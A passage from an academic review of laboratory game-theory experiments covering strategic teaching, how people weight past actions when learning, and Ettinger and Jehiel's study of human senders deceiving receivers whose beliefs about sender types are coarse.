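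As Player 1, people won more points against fictitious play than against the strategic program, but as Player 2 they did equally well against both. When 64 other students played each other, only 15 per cent of the students playing as Player 2 beat their opponents. Those in the Player 2 role used the action with the big prize 45 to 48 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent. The ability to exploit a frequency learner therefore depended on the role as well as the person, although the two roles are equivalent in equilibrium.

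### Teaching another person

Economists use the term strategic teaching for giving up payoff now to change what an opponent expects later. Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing down rational players*, found that people do this, and that the more tenacious teachers got their favourite outcome and left their opponents worse off. Their game has three pure equilibria, one best for the row player, one best for the column player, and one a compromise. Over 30 rounds, just over half of the pairs settled on an equilibrium, five on the row player's favourite, four on the column player's, and none on the compromise.

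In *Convergence*, Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) had 64 New York students play two games in fixed pairs, for 20 rounds each. Each game has three actions per player and one pure equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for both players. Before every round, the students stated their beliefs about their partner's next action and were paid for accuracy. These reports make teaching visible, because a teacher chooses an action that isn't the best reply to her stated beliefs.

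In one game 17 of 32 pairs reached the equilibrium and stayed there, and in the other 16 of 32 did. When people departed from their best reply in the first ten rounds, they chose the equilibrium action 62 per cent of the time in the first game and 46 per cent in the second. If they had erred at random, they would have chosen it 33 per cent of the time. In pairs that settled, the first player to switch to the equilibrium action had typically played it for three or four rounds before it became the best reply to her own beliefs. The second player's actions changed at about the same time as her beliefs.

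Teaching also responded to incentives. In *Learning and Sophistication*, Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) used four games, each with a good and a bad equilibrium. The partner prefers his action in the good equilibrium only if he expects the teacher to play her part in it more than 80 per cent of the time. If he bases that expectation on how often she has played each action, she needs more than four plays of the good equilibrium's action to make up for each play of the bad one's.

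| Teacher's gain per round in the good equilibrium | Cost of each round of teaching | Pairs that reached the good equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4 | 53% |
| 28 | 12 | 38% |
| 8 | 4 | 42% |
| 8 | 12 | 27% |

The order is what one would expect, but the percentages come from only 15 to 19 pairs per game, so chance could account for much of the difference.

### Do people count?

Hyndman and colleagues used the stated beliefs to estimate how quickly each person discounted old evidence. In their model, an action seen k rounds before the latest one has weight γ^k. If γ is 0, only the latest action matters, and if γ is 1, beliefs follow fictitious play. Players who followed a teacher successfully had an average γ of 0.56 in one game and 0.62 in the other. In pairs that never settled, the average was 0.85 in both games.

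Suppose a teacher switches to a new action after a partner has long seen the old one. A partner with a γ of 0.56 thinks the new action more likely than not after two rounds, and a partner with a γ of 0.85 does so after five. A fictitious player who has seen ten rounds of the old action needs more than ten rounds of the new one. Teachers who failed gave up after 5.6 rounds on average. One student saw a partner play the equilibrium action ten times in a row and never came to expect it enough to respond, although responding from the fourth round would have raised the student's earnings by 37 per cent.

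So people do learn from frequencies, but most of them give older actions less weight. When γ is below 1, a learner's beliefs depend on the order of actions, so the history swap doesn't work exactly against him.

Dürsch and colleagues also compared the rules with human choices. Fictitious play and replying to the last quantity fit those choices better than the other rules when people played each other in a similar market game, but worst when people played computers. The good fit in games between people may only mean that the players stayed near the equilibrium, where both rules also end up. People playing each other produced 9 per cent less than the equilibrium quantity, while those playing computers produced 33 per cent more. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may treat other people more fairly, fear retaliation, or think them harder to fool.

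### A test of coarse reasoning about types

These experiments have no commitment types, so they can't test how opponents judge what kind of player they face. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) added a commitment type in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*. In their game, a sender and a receiver meet for 20 periods. In each period, the sender learns whether a randomly drawn state is 0 or 1 and reports it, truthfully or not. The receiver picks a number from 0 to 1 and then finds out the state. If his number is off by e, he earns 1 − e² and a human sender earns e². Payoffs in period 5 count five times as much.

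One sender in five is a machine that always tells the truth, so a single lie proves that the sender is human. Given the payoffs, the receiver does best by moving away from the message by exactly the probability he assigns to a lie, so his choice directly measures his distrust.

The ten baseline sessions each had eight human senders, two machines and ten receivers, who played the game five times with changing partners, for 500 pairings. Including the variants, the experiment had 23 sessions and 417 participants, mostly Paris undergraduates, who earned €15.45 on average. Receivers knew the share of machines and that human senders lie half the time on average. To make that average true, Ettinger and Jehiel gave each human sender a quota of 9, 10 or 11 lies for the 20 periods. In the baseline, nobody told receivers that human senders gain from misleading them.

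A coarse receiver, like the opponents in Jehiel and Samuelson's model, assumes that human senders lie half the time in every period. Each true message therefore halves the odds that the sender is human. After four true messages, the weights are 0.8/16 = 0.05 for a human and 0.2 for a machine, so the receiver is 80 per cent sure that he faces a machine and expects a lie with probability 0.1. A sender who understands this tells the truth four times and lies in period 5, which Ettinger and Jehiel call the deceptive tactic.

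The standard prediction is the sequential equilibrium, in which receivers know how senders behave in each period and everyone best-replies after every history. If all human senders used the deceptive tactic, receivers would believe the first four messages and distrust the fifth, and the tactic would not be profitable. Senders therefore randomise over when to tell their first lie. Only 14 per cent use the deceptive tactic, and it earns the same as lying earlier, about 238 points over the first five periods (with payoffs multiplied by 100, as in the experiment).

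Ettinger and Jehiel's alternative assumes that a quarter of senders and receivers are sophisticated and the rest are coarse. Coarse senders ignore the effect of a lie on later trust and randomise evenly. Sophisticated receivers act like coarse ones until period 5 and then become wary. The table shows the predicted distrust of a sender who hasn't lied yet.

| Period | Sequential equilibrium | Coarse receiver | Sophisticated receiver in the alternative model |
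|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

### Which predictions held

In the baseline, 28 per cent of human senders used the deceptive tactic, twice the share the standard model predicts. Ettinger and Jehiel's alternative model gives 27 per cent, but they chose its share of sophisticated players to match the observed rate. The payoffs, the receivers' behaviour and the results of the variants test the model better.

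Deceptive senders averaged 361 points over the first five periods, and senders who lied earlier averaged 292. In a sequential equilibrium there should be no difference. The alternative model's formulas imply about 371 and 235, which is nearly right for the deceptive senders but too low for the others. One likely reason for the underestimate is that receivers' choices after a lie were scattered around the safe guess of one half, and any scatter raises the average squared error and therefore the sender's payoff.

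Of the receivers who had heard four true messages, 57 per cent never became more distrustful from one period to the next, as the model predicts for coarse receivers. Another 24 per cent became more distrustful only in period 5, as it predicts for sophisticated receivers. Their distrust was justified because a sender who had told the truth four times was slightly more likely to be a human about to lie than a machine. Over the first five periods, this second group earned 79 points more in expectation than the first, close to the 80 the model predicted.

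The variants give a more mixed picture. The table shows how many human senders used the deceptive tactic.

| Sessions | Pairings | Sequential equilibrium | Alternative model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 14% | 27% | 28% |
| Only one sender in ten is a machine | 150 | 7.5% | 27% | 25% |
| Period 5 counts ten times as much | 150 | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| Receivers know the senders' payoffs | 200 | 14% | 27% | 19% |
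| The game ends after period 5 | 300 | 14% | 27% | 5% |

Halving the number of machines hardly changed the senders' behaviour, which is strong evidence against the sequential equilibrium. The evidence in the third row is less clear. Ettinger and Jehiel count it in their model's favour, because the standard theory predicts more deception when period 5 matters more and they observed less of it. But the observed level of 19 per cent is almost exactly what the standard theory predicts for those sessions. When receivers knew the senders' payoffs, the level of deception was between the two predictions.

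Neither theory explains the result in the last row. Senders who toss a coin in every period would produce the deceptive tactic about 3 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed rate. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that people may reason differently in a simpler game. But these sessions also had no quota of lies, so the shorter game may not be the cause.

### What else could explain the data

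The quota is also a problem for the baseline, because a sender who has to tell about ten truths may tell them when little is at stake and save a lie for period 5 without thinking about trust. In addition, the quota fixes the average that receivers rely on, whereas in Jehiel and Samuelson's model that average has to arise from the strategic players' own choices. This experiment can't show whether it would.

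Some of the receivers classed as coarse may simply have been slow to react. A receiver who chose the same level of distrust in all five periods would count as coarse, because Ettinger and Jehiel require only that distrust never rises. Average distrust of senders who hadn't lied fell from 0.33 in period 1 to just under 0.29 in period 5, while the alternative model predicts a fall from 0.40 to 0.20. People who barely revise their beliefs are easy to deceive in period 5, whatever they think about types. A second classification method, which allows for mistakes, produced similar groups, but slow updating remains a plausible partial explanation.

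Receivers in the baseline also had little reason to expect a lie specifically in period 5, since they didn't know what senders wanted. Knowing the senders' payoffs made little difference at first. In the first two games of the sessions where receivers knew them, the deceptive tactic earned 375 and 386 points, compared with 298 and 257 for lying earlier. From the third game on, it had no advantage.

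Receivers learned a lot from being deceived. In the last two baseline games, 30 per cent of those who had met a deceptive sender before were wary in period 5, compared with 3 per cent of the others. When receivers knew the senders' payoffs, these shares were 60 and 17 per cent. Coarse reasoning therefore describes beginners best. Ettinger and Jehiel reply that beginners keep arriving in real markets and often know the past averages without having been deceived themselves.

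Griessinger and colleagues found a larger share of sophisticated players. Most of their participants behaved as if they allowed for their own influence on the opponent, and simpler rules fit only about a third of them better. Their game has no types to infer, and participants played 100 rounds against the same opponent, so it doesn't directly test Ettinger and Jehiel's model. But the result suggests that the share of sophisticated players depends on the game rather than being fixed at a quarter of the population.

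### Reputation and near-indifference

There is good evidence that people build reputations and then use them. The deceptive senders did so, and Ettinger and Jehiel note that earlier experiments with chain-store and lending games found behaviour roughly in line with sequential equilibrium. Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed a game by Fehr, Kübler and Danz in which the column player's Stackelberg action leads to an outcome that both players prefer to the Nash equilibrium. Six of 27 pairs settled on that outcome, and in all six the column player abandoned it in the last round for a higher immediate payoff. In Villeval's experiment on financial markets, people with a reputation to protect switched from detectable lies to deniable ones.

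Holding an opponent near indifference is a more specific skill, because the patient player has to alternate between exploiting her reputation and rebuilding it. Ettinger and Jehiel's senders couldn't do this, because the machines never lied, so a single lie ended a sender's reputation for good. If the machines lied one time in ten, a sender could lie, rebuild trust and lie again. The column players in the six pairs could have occasionally played their more profitable action if their partners judged them by frequencies, but once they had settled, they waited until the last round to do so.

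The closest evidence comes from games with two actions and a mixed equilibrium. Griessinger and colleagues' first players came closer to using each action at the equilibrium frequency against fictitious play than against the strategic program. That frequency makes the opponent indifferent, so it would result from deliberately keeping the opponent indifferent, but also from simply randomising at that frequency. Telling these apart would require checking whether people timed each action to coincide with the reply they wanted.

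Dürsch and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with different results. Coricelli found that people exploited a biased form of fictitious play in zero-sum games in which each player had two actions. Shachat and Swarthout tested other learning programs in games with only a mixed equilibrium and found that people played much the same way against the programs as against each other.
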